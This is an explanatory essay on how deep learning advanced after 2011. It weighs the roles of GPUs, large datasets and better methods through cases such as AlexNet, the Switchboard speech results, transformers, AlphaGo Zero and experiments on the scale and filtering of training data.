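# Deep learning since 2011: big data, computing power and the goal of artificial general intelligence

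## What deep learning, big data and AGI mean, and where they stood in 2011

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple numerical units arranged in layers, and the strengths of the connections between units are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer's rules. Researchers first described such networks in the 1940s, but for decades other methods usually worked better. After 2011, neural networks trained on large datasets with fast chips quickly overtook those methods in speech recognition, computer vision, translation and games.

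Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities as broad as a human's, at about human level or above, though definitions differ. The goal is an old one, but in 2011 few researchers spoke of building AGI. The largest AI companies now name it as their aim, and some people in the field look beyond it to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields.

### How a network learns

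Suppose a program has to estimate the monthly rent of a flat, in thousands of euros, from its number of rooms. A very small network for this has two connections in a row. The first multiplies the input x by a weight w1 to give the value h of a "hidden" unit in the middle. The second multiplies h by a weight w2 to give the output y. The weights are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Say they start at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1.5. For a flat with two rooms, h = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and y = 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, or 1,500 euros. The real rent is 2,000 euros, so the output should have been 2.

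Training needs a measure of error to reduce, which researchers call the loss. Here it can be the squared difference, (1.5 − 2)² = 0.25. The next job is to find out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and backpropagation does this by working from the output towards the input:

- The loss changes with y at a rate of 2 × (1.5 − 2) = −1.
- Since y = w2 × h, the loss changes with w2 at a rate of −1 × 1 = −1.
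- The rate for the hidden unit is −1 × w2 = −1.5, and so the rate for w1 is −1.5 × 2 = −3.

The two rates for the weights, −3 and −1, make up the gradient. Gradient descent then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe it in a review of the field. With a step size of 0.01, w1 rises to 0.53 and w2 to 1.51. The output for the same flat is now 1.60 and the loss has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16. Large networks learn in the same way. They have many units in each layer, and each unit also applies a simple non-linear function such as max(0, z), without which a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. (All the values in the example are positive, so that function would leave them alone.)

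One flat is not enough to set the weights well. Suppose another flat has three rooms and rents for 2,100 euros. The adjusted network predicts 2,400, so the next step lowers both weights. Training ends with weights that are a compromise among all the examples. A network with millions of weights and few examples can fit every example exactly and still predict the rent of a new flat badly, which is why large networks need so much data.

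Researchers train networks on text in the same way. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so a probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 50% gives 0.69. A large language model is a large neural network trained to predict text this way, usually with further training to follow instructions and to reason. Some of that further training is reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward instead of labelled examples.

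The rent example takes only a handful of multiplications per step, but larger models take far more. Researchers call the amount of calculation used to train or run a model its compute, and they count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two decimal numbers. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain networks on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems. The best network had 12.11 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours and needed more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, which is equivalent to processing over 80 million images, or roughly 1,400 passes through the training set. Repeating the same images that often would have risked the failure described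 above, so the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped them all before every pass, and hardly any picture came up twice.

The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with the previous record of 39. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than advances in algorithms and software. An improvement of four digits is weak evidence for that, especially as they did not separate the effect of the fast chip from that of the warped images. It is more telling that they used plain backpropagation, which they called "ancient", without the layer-by-layer preliminary training that earlier deep networks of this kind had relied on.

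### Why graphics processors suit the work

The graphics card ran the training steps about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor (CPU), on which the 114.5-hour run would have taken about half a year. The card's chip, a graphics processing unit (GPU), does many calculations in parallel. Engineers built GPUs for video games, and Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that the size of the games market drove their price down. Neural network researchers could therefore buy supercomputer parts cheaply without paying to develop them.

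GPUs suit neural networks because of the arithmetic involved. To compute a layer, a program multiplies a matrix of weights by the list of values from the previous layer, and each entry in the result can be computed independently. A CPU devotes much of its circuitry to storing recent data and deciding what to do next, while a GPU devotes more to calculation. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) used a card with 240 cores, the same model of card that Cireşan's group used. With a network of 45 million parameters, Raina and colleagues processed a million training examples in about 29 minutes, compared with more than a day on a two-core CPU. They estimated that training a network of 100 million parameters would take about a day instead of several weeks. The comparable networks they found in the literature had between 1.6 and 3.8 million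 parameters.

These gains were hard to achieve. When Raina's team multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the job took about 20 milliseconds, of which the multiplication took only 0.5% and moving data to and from the card took the rest. The team got its speed by keeping all the parameters on the card throughout training. Until 2007, when the chip company Nvidia released a general programming language for its cards, programmers also had to write their calculations as graphics operations. Reported speed-ups from this period range from about 10 to 100 times, depending on the network, the code and the CPU used for comparison. The highest figure comes from a later paper by the Lugano group, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), which reports that training on a CPU would take weeks, months or even years.

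### Big data

*On the Origin(s) of the Term "Big Data"* (Diebold, 2020) traces the phrase to lunch-table conversations in the mid-1990s at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, which was using it in advertisements by 1996. In 2001 Doug Laney, an analyst at the research firm META Group, gave the idea its usual definition, the "three Vs" of volume, variety and velocity. The phrase spread through the 2000s and reached the general public in 2012, when the World Economic Forum discussed it at Davos and the US government put $200 million into research programmes.

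The phrase "big data" describes a supply of data, whatever method is used to analyse it. Diebold lists neural networks alongside random forests, a quite different statistical method, as ways of handling it. The belief that more data beats cleverer methods did not begin with deep learning. Raina and colleagues pointed to work from 2001 and 2007 on language modelling and spelling correction, in which simple classical models had beaten newer and more complex ones because they could learn from far more text. Training a network like the one in the rent example also requires the right answer for every case, and almost none of the data accumulating on the web and in company warehouses came with one.

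### The field in 2011

In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton divide AI into two traditions. In the one inspired by logic, people write down symbols and rules of inference, while in the one inspired by the brain, the machine learns its own representations from data. Much of the successful AI of 2011 combined elements of both, learning from data but using features that people had designed, such as a count of the edges at each angle in a patch of an image. Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, recalled in his January 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, that even in 2012 computer vision systems were complicated, multi-stage and heavily hand-engineered. In digit recognition, the trend had been towards increasingly elaborate support vector machines, a statistical method that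 separates two classes by the widest possible gap.

Neural networks were a minority interest. According to Hinton, machine learning researchers had largely given up on backpropagation by the 1990s because it seemed unable to make good use of many hidden layers. Backpropagation sends the error backward through the network, and at each layer the error is multiplied by the weights and by the slope of the function used in each unit. Most networks then used an S-shaped function whose slope is at most 1/4. Unless large weights make up for it, ten layers shrink the error signal to about a millionth, and the early layers barely learn.

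Researchers dispute how complete the neglect was. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in their 2015 review that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks, which suit images, until an image-recognition contest in 2012. Schmidhuber objected in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that such networks, running on GPUs, had already won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with half the error rate of humans. Both sides were defending their own place in the history, but their statements are compatible, because a method can win a contest while most of the field still works on something else.

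The AI system that the public heard about in 2011 was IBM's Watson. Its project leader, Ferrucci (2013), recounts that it beat two human champions at the American quiz show Jeopardy! on 14 January, in a match broadcast a month later. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), published a few months before the match, explains the design and describes no deep neural network. Watson combined more than 100 techniques for analysing language, searching texts and weighing evidence. Given a clue, it searched its store of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, drew up several hundred candidate answers, cut them to about 100, and ran more than 50 scoring programs over the evidence for each.

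The Watson team gives the example of the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." A retrieved passage states that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Scorers that match words rate Ford and Nixon about equally. A scorer that compares grammatical and logical structure rates Nixon higher, because Nixon is the one pardoned in the passage and the answer must be the person pardoned. Machine learning came in at the last step, when a model trained on old questions combined the scores into a single confidence level. Watson pressed the buzzer only if that level was high enough. The team also used reinforcement learning for game strategy.

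Watson had ample computing power. A single processor took two hours to answer one question, so IBM spread the work across 2,500 cores to cut the time to between three and five seconds. The team's 5,500 development experiments averaged about 2,000 processor hours each. But Ferrucci and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson to the one Cireşan's group drew in the same year. They held that no single algorithm solves problems like this and that progress comes from engineering many components into one system. Their view was the easier one to defend in 2011, when Watson was on television and neural networks' lead in recognizing handwritten digits was only four digits.

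They were also modest about what a win would mean, writing that Jeopardy! did not cover all of question answering, let alone intelligence in general. Such modesty was typical. Many of AI's founders had predicted in the 1950s that machines would match human intelligence within a generation. Funding dried up in the 1970s, investors lost confidence again around 1990, and much of the surviving research continued under other names and with narrower aims.

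### What caused the change, and who chose the goal

In his 2015 slides, Hinton listed four problems with backpropagation in 1986: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong non-linear function in each unit. The figure for computers is plausible as an order of magnitude. At the rate Cireşan's group gives, a 100-fold to 1,000-fold gain every decade, computing power per euro grew between 100,000-fold and 30-million-fold from 1986 to 2011. People often use the first two problems to explain everything that followed, but the last two are faults of method, and both bear on the shrinking error signal. The function max(0, z), for example, has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it passes the error back undiminished. Hinton did not estimate how much each problem contributed.

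The first question is how far data and computing power caused the breakthroughs. The main rival explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, which researchers measure as the fall in the compute needed to reach the same performance. A famous result is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the winning team has usually changed the data, the hardware and the method at once. Controlled experiments separate these causes by varying one and holding the others fixed. Some have produced scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict the loss from the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute. However, experiments cover only a few kinds of network, so researchers need statistics across many systems to see what happened in the field as a whole.

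How AGI became the goal depends on what people wanted, which experiments on neural networks cannot directly show. The evidence is in what founders wrote to each other, what their companies promised and signed, and what researchers said in surveys. Public statements need particular care, because a company that announces a grand aim may also be trying to attract staff and investors.

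## The contests and systems that established deep learning, 2009 to 2017

### Speech recognition

Speech was the first large commercial field in which deep networks clearly beat the established method. The two main parts of a speech recognizer in 2010 were a hidden Markov model, which represented which sounds can follow which, and a model that scored how well each short slice of the recording matched each possible sound. The second was usually a Gaussian mixture, a statistical description of the different ways a sound can be spoken. Researchers had tried neural networks for this scoring since the 1980s. As Dong Yu of Microsoft Research explains in Chang's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (2011), the networks performed worse than the older models on large vocabularies once someone found a better way to train the older models.

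Yu's group at Microsoft returned to neural networks in 2010, with help from George Dahl, an intern from Toronto. Earlier deep networks for speech had recognized phonemes, the 30 or so basic sounds in a dictionary's pronunciation guide. The group trained its network to recognize thousands of shorter fragments called senones, although researchers commonly assumed that a network could not learn so many. The network reduced errors on voice searches by 16% in relative terms.

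Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, then tried the method on Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded phone calls. They trained a network with 66 million connections on more than 300 hours of speech, and a training run took about 20 days. The score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a caller says "ring me back on Monday" and the program writes "ring me Bach Monday", one word out of five is wrong and another is missing, so the rate is 40%. The network cut the rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of a third. Frank Seide told Chang that he had hoped for 16 to 20%. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the reduction at over 40% after two more years of work.

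Yu attributes the jump to a choice of method, the use of senones. But the group also used GPUs to speed up its experiments, and networks with thousands of outputs would have been much harder to develop without GPUs.

### Traffic signs and other small datasets

Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber in Lugano won image contests with surprisingly little data. They used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and apply the same weights at every position. For the traffic-sign benchmark they had only 26,640 training images. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* describes how the group trained 25 of these networks in 37 hours on four GPUs and averaged their answers. Together the networks misread 68 of 12,569 test signs, or 0.54%, a third of the next best program's error rate. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs with 50,000 training images in ten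 categories, the group cut the best published error rate from 18.5% to 11.2%.

The Lugano group's results are better evidence for fast chips than for big data. The group altered its training images, as it had with the handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, shifting each training picture by at most 5% lowered a network's error from 28% to 20%. Altered copies need more computation but no new labels, and the group had ample computing power. By its estimate, an ordinary processor of 2011 was more than 60,000 times faster than one from the early 1990s, and well-written GPU code was another 50 to 100 times faster. Together, these gains make a speedup of at least three million times. Without GPUs, training on a set of nearly a million handwritten Chinese characters would have taken more than a year.

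### ImageNet and AlexNet

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, an image collection, in 2009. They took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by meaning. They collected pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The collection grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images from it.

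The philosopher Ravit Dotan and the computer scientist Smitha Milli compare this with PASCAL VOC, the established contest of the time, which had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. The ImageNet contest ran alongside PASCAL VOC as a "taster" for its first two years. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020), Dotan and Milli quote Deng, who remembers sceptics asking why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object when programs could not recognize even one well.

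The contest's main score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right category was not among a program's five guesses. In 2012 a Toronto team entered the network now known as AlexNet and won with an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters in eight layers, five of them convolutional. The team trained it for five to six days on two gaming GPUs, going through the 1.2 million images about 90 times.

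A single AlexNet network had an error rate of 18.2%, and an average of five had 16.4%. The team reached the winning 15.3% by adding two networks that had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. More than ten times as many images thus lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. With only the 1.2 million images that every team had, AlexNet still led by almost ten points. A larger dataset therefore cannot explain why it beat its rivals, though a network of that size would hardly have worked on the smaller datasets of the 2000s. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, gives the size of the database AlexNet used as 14 million images, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the network needed them all.

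The convolutional design greatly reduced the number of weights. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. If each of the layer's 290,400 units had a separate weight for each of the 150,528 input values, the layer would need about 44 billion.

Krizhevsky's team used rectified linear units, which compute max(0, z), as its hidden units. On CIFAR-10, a small network with these units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with S-shaped units. At the rate of hardware progress that Cireşan and colleagues give, chips would have taken two and a half to four years to become six times faster. Krizhevsky's team wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the old units.

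Even 1.2 million images were too few to train 60 million parameters without overfitting, which the team reduced mainly through data augmentation and dropout. The data augmentation was similar to that used in Lugano. The program cut random patches of 224 by 224 pixels out of pictures of 256 by 256 and flipped some of them left to right, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 very similar versions of each picture. For dropout, each time the network processed a training image, the program switched off each unit in two of the large upper layers with a probability of one half, so that no unit could depend on particular other units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

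In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) tested ImageNet networks with and without two large upper layers. The extra parameters in these layers improved the results a great deal with dropout but made them worse without it.

The AlexNet team also measured several smaller choices one at a time:

| Design choice | Reduction in top-1 error (points) | Reduction in top-5 error (points) |
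|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs, instead of one GPU and half as many filters per convolutional layer | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Making neighbouring filters compete | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Varying the colours of training pictures | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping the regions that the network summarizes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Keeping any one of the middle layers | about 2 | not given |

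The top-1 error counts only the program's first guess. No effect in the table is nearly as large as the lead over the runner-up. The first row understates the value of a second GPU because the smaller network kept most of the full network's parameters. The team reports no contest score for a network without rectified units or without dropout, so its ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) omit the two methods it relied on most.

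In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the disappointments of the 1980s to a lack of data and computing power, the first two of Hinton's four problems. In an epilogue, they call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". They also write that error rates fell by a further factor of three by 2015. The contest's training set had not grown, so that improvement came from better hardware, deeper networks and other technical advances.

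### The cat network and its cheaper copy

A few months before the contest, Google had drawn attention with a much larger system. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion parameters, without labels, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to compress each picture and reconstruct it. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores, using software that Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) describe in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*.

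The researchers then looked for single units that responded to particular things. The best unit for cats told pictures with cat faces from other pictures 74.8% of the time, only 10 points above the 64.8% that answering "no cat" every time would have scored. The best unit for human faces scored 81.7%. When the team retrained the network without the frames in which a face detector had found a face, that figure fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from the videos.

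Le and colleagues also trained the network to name objects in a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. It got 19.2% right, compared with 16.1% without training on the unlabelled pictures and 16.7% for the best earlier method. On the same version, with a different split of the images, a slightly deeper AlexNet got 32.6% right. AlexNet had only about a sixteenth as many parameters as the Google network, but it shared its filter weights across the picture, which the Google network did not.

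Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the cat experiment on three servers with four GPUs each. They kept the design close to Google's and trained a network of 1.8 billion parameters in a couple of days. The results were similar to Google's, at 88.2% for faces and 73.0% for cats, where guessing would score 64.7%. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's hardware at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000.

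Coates and colleagues also used 16 servers to train a network with 11.2 billion parameters, the largest at the time. Its best units did worse than the smaller network's, scoring 86.5% for faces and 69.4% for cats. The researchers had hardly changed the design and suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

### Translation and the transformer

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google applied neural networks to translation, where the input and output sentences usually differ in length. One network read the sentence word by word and turned it into a list of numbers, and another wrote the translation from that list. They trained the networks on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences for about ten days on eight GPUs. Five such systems combined scored 34.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. A conventional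 system that pieced together translated phrases scored 33.3.

One of their tricks was to feed in the source sentence backwards, which put its first words close to the first words of the translation. This raised a single system's score from 25.9 to 30.6 with no new data or hardware, a gain three times as large as the final lead over the conventional system.

Encoding a long sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers loses detail. In the same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio therefore added attention, which lets the second network draw on different parts of the source sentence as it writes each word. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, built a network that relied on attention alone to relate words. They named it the transformer, and most large language models are based on it.

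In a transformer, the program computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token's description, it multiplies the token's query with the key of every token in the sentence, which gives a score for each pair. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values, which gives the new description. In "the lamp fell because it was loose", for example, the scores for "it" might be 2 with "lamp", 1 with "loose" and 0 with "fell", ignoring the other words. Raising e to the power of each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing these by their total gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new description of "it" comes mostly from "lamp". Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values.

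Earlier translation networks had to finish one word before starting on the next. During training, a transformer handles all the words of a sentence at once in large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. The larger version scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English–German benchmark, more than two points above the previous best. A smaller version, trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, also beat every earlier published system. The benchmark's training data had not changed, so the gain here came from a better method that made unusually good use of the chips.

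### Atari and Go

A program can generate its own training data by playing games. At DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained networks to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. The network estimates the total future reward for each possible action. If an action earns 1 point and the network's estimate for the best next action is 5, training moves the estimate for the first action toward 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, where the factor 0.99 gives later rewards slightly less weight. The program stores past moves and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order.

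The version the group published in 2015 used one design to learn 49 games. The group trained a new network for each game on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. The system reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 games. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

Go was harder because it has far too many possible positions to search. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and both guided a search through possible continuations. The network that suggested moves first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

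AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, is hard to reconcile with the view that big data explains deep learning's success, because it used no human games. It was given only the rules and started with random play. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, and the network learned to predict the move this search selected and the eventual winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

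DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human players' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day, so human data was unnecessary and eventually a handicap.

AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, at about 200 moves each, contain roughly a billion positions, over 30 times as many as the human games supplied. Computation produced these positions, so nobody had to collect or label them. At 1,600 simulations a move, this took more than a trillion evaluations of a position. Dotan and Milli reproduce a chart of training compute by the AI company OpenAI, with AlphaGo Zero at the top. The case supports the narrower claim that networks need many examples and that computing power can sometimes produce them. This works in Go because a program can apply the rules perfectly and determine for certain who won.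 A program cannot generate correctly labelled photographs of traffic signs that way.

Better methods also made the program stronger. DeepMind reported that a newer type of network added over 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and that merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games.

### When did the era begin?

People who say that deep learning took off in 2012 usually mean AlexNet's victory on 30 September. Schmidhuber prefers an earlier date. His group's networks won connected handwriting contests in 2009 and, by his count, four computer vision contests between 15 May 2011 and 20 September 2012. The Switchboard speech recognition result came out in August 2011. Matthew Zeiler, a winner of the 2013 ImageNet contest, said in an interview that Dotan and Milli cite that earlier speech results were promising but "didn't take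 off publicly as much".

Deep networks first beat other methods in open competition between 2009 and 2011, depending on how much weight one gives to handwriting contests. Most researchers switched to deep networks later. For computer vision, ImageNet's entry lists are good evidence of when this happened, as they contain no deep networks in 2010 or 2011, one in 2012 and almost only deep networks by 2014. The earlier wins also matter for explaining why deep learning succeeded, because they came on modest datasets.

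### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep networks, which first lost and then won. Backpropagation existed by the 1960s or 1970s, and researchers used it to train convolutional networks in 1989, but most of the field accepted deep networks only after 2010. Hooker blames most of the delay on CPUs, which repeatedly have to wait for data from memory. Most of the specialized AI machines that companies built in the 1980s suited logic programming, and neural network chips had too few customers to fund their development. She credits the later success of deep networks to the GPU, which she calls a "fluke".

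Hooker's history is broadly right but overstates some points. She writes that training networks with many layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible", but Google's cat network had nine layers and ran on CPUs. By 2012, GPUs mattered because they made training such networks affordable for a university. She also describes the cheaper copy of that network as using two CPU cores and four GPUs, while Coates and colleagues report three servers with four GPUs each.

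Luck was only part of the explanation. Raina's group and the Lugano group noticed what the chips could do and spent a lot of effort on programming them, and any other team in the ImageNet contest could have bought the same cards. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software for chips before they are widely available, which creates a market for them.

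More importantly, the hardware lottery argument depends on there being ideas that failed but would have succeeded on different hardware. Hooker's best candidate is the capsule network, a 2017 design that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. This shows that existing hardware can put unusual designs at a disadvantage, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded without it. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

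Her warning about the future does not depend on that history. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the lottery helped deep learning, because GPUs sped up the work, but that chips tuned for transformers could now hold back whatever might replace them.

### Did the benchmarks favour deep learning?

Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet persuaded the field, when earlier contest wins had not, because it changed the conditions under which researchers compared methods. One method may do better with little data and another with a lot, so their ranking depends on the test. ImageNet's winner needed many images and a lot of computing power, and after 2012 researchers increasingly judged all methods under those conditions, in which deep networks do best. Companies then built software and chips for deep learning, which reinforced the commitment to it. Dotan and Milli add that judging methods this way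 is also a political choice, because it favours organizations that own data and computers and gives little weight to privacy or energy use.

The contest scored entries on accuracy and did not account for the electricity or labels they required. A contest that limited training images or computing time might well have had a different winner, but nobody ran one on that scale.

Deep learning's lead did not necessarily come from the choice of benchmark. The Lugano networks had already beaten other methods on tens of thousands of images, although they used a lot of computing power. Deng and Li's team built ImageNet before anyone had entered a deep network in the contest, and for two years all the entries used other methods. Commercial use also provided a test that academics did not design. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu put deep networks into their products within a few years, and they had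 to pay for the computers. Dotan and Milli could correctly reply that these are the firms with data and machines to spare, which limits what the firms' choice proves about methods for everyone else.

### Why the cases cannot settle the causes

AlexNet was trained on far more labelled images and with a far faster chip than the convolutional networks of 1989, and it also used different hidden units and dropout. Nobody trained the versions in between, such as a 1989 design on 2012 data and chips, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

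Even a full set of such tests might not yield a single answer, because the causes depend on one another. Dropout made large upper layers useful by correcting a problem those layers caused, so the credit each receives depends on which is added first. A researcher who starts with the layers will see them do harm and give dropout all the credit, while one who starts with dropout will give the layers much of it. GPUs and big datasets are also interdependent, since neither helps a neural network much without the other.

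Landmark results are also a biased sample, because only successes become landmarks. Groups that bought more machines or collected more data and saw no improvement had little reason to publish. The 11-billion-parameter network that did worse than its smaller predecessor is one of the few published exceptions.

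## Experiments on the amount and quality of training data

The best-known early experiment on the amount of training data, reported in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001), tested four standard methods, none of them deep networks. The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Most researchers at the time compared their methods on a million words of text or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of English and trained each method on larger and larger portions of it. All four were still improving at a billion words, and the worst method trained on a billion words did better than the best trained on a million.

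They suggested that the field might gain more from collecting text than from refining methods. Their experiment needed no labelling by hand, because every sentence already contained the word its writer had chosen, but they acknowledged that other tasks would often lack such ready-made answers. A reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested the suggestion on the even simpler task of estimating how often each word occurs. With a billion words of text, the estimates became stable for many words, but for some they never did.

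In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate ones with less. They noted that an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They argued from experience with language software rather than from an experiment, and gave no particular reason to prefer neural networks.

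### Three hundred million images

By 2017, vision researchers had hardly tested the effect of larger training sets. Chips had become faster and networks deeper since AlexNet, but most researchers still trained on the roughly one million pictures from the ImageNet contest. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used an internal Google collection of 300 million web images. A program had labelled the images from web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, the program confused tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses.

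The group trained a 101-layer network on these images, then trained it further to find objects in photographs and draw a box around each. They repeated this with random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. On a detection score from 0 to 100, the network reached 31.9 with 30 million images and 36.8 with all 300 million. From 10 million to 300 million images, the score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images.

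A logarithmic gain means that each tenfold increase in images adds the same number of points. Going from 30 million to 300 million images added 4.9 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.9 points would require 3 billion images, and 4.9 more would require 30 billion. Doubling the collection would add about 1.5 points, whether it started at 30 million images or 3 billion. Sun's group saw no flattening at 300 million images, though the curve must flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100. According to the review *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a 2018 study that used 3.5 billion Instagram pictures also found logarithmic gains.

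Sun's group increased the amount of computation along with the amount of data. Each network made four passes through its images, so the one trained on 300 million took 30 times as many training steps as the one trained on 10 million. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation. The full run used 50 GPUs for two months. Clean labels also mattered a great deal. A network trained only on ImageNet went through its 1.2 million images about 150 times and scored 34.5. This was better than the network trained on 30 million badly labelled images, which had taken slightly fewer training steps.

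### Text that supplies its own answers

The need for labels was still the obstacle. Self-supervised learning removes it by hiding part of the data and training the network to fill it in. With text, the hidden part is usually the next token. After "she poured the tea into the", for example, the original sentence supplies the answer, "cup". A page of 1,000 tokens contains 999 such exercises. Banko and Brill had taken answers from text in the same way, but only for a handful of confusable words, whereas language models do it for every word.

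Language models can learn from any text, without labels, so developers could train them on the web. The developers' main source is Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the text used for this stage of training as essentially the whole web, or at least a massive portion of it. Google's cat network had also learned without labels, but this only modestly improved its ability to name objects.

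### Choosing the text

Much of the web is spam, menus and duplicates, so developers filter it. For years it was hard to tell which filters worked, because each group changed its network and training method along with its data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) therefore reverses the ImageNet contest by having all entrants use the same training program and compete on their choice of text. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and tests models with between 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters on 53 tasks.

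The organizers ran 416 experiments of their own. Their best filter was a simple classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to examples of good text. The trained network scored 35.7 on a core set of tasks when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were a mixture of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. On this scale, 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Keeping the best 20% of pages instead of the best 10% lowered the score to 38.7. Selecting the pages that other pages link to most gave a worse result than leaving out this selection step.

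The clearest comparison is with FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered dataset. Li's group trained networks of the same size on both:

| Dataset | Training tokens | Core score | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DataComp-LM's selection | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DataComp-LM's selection | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

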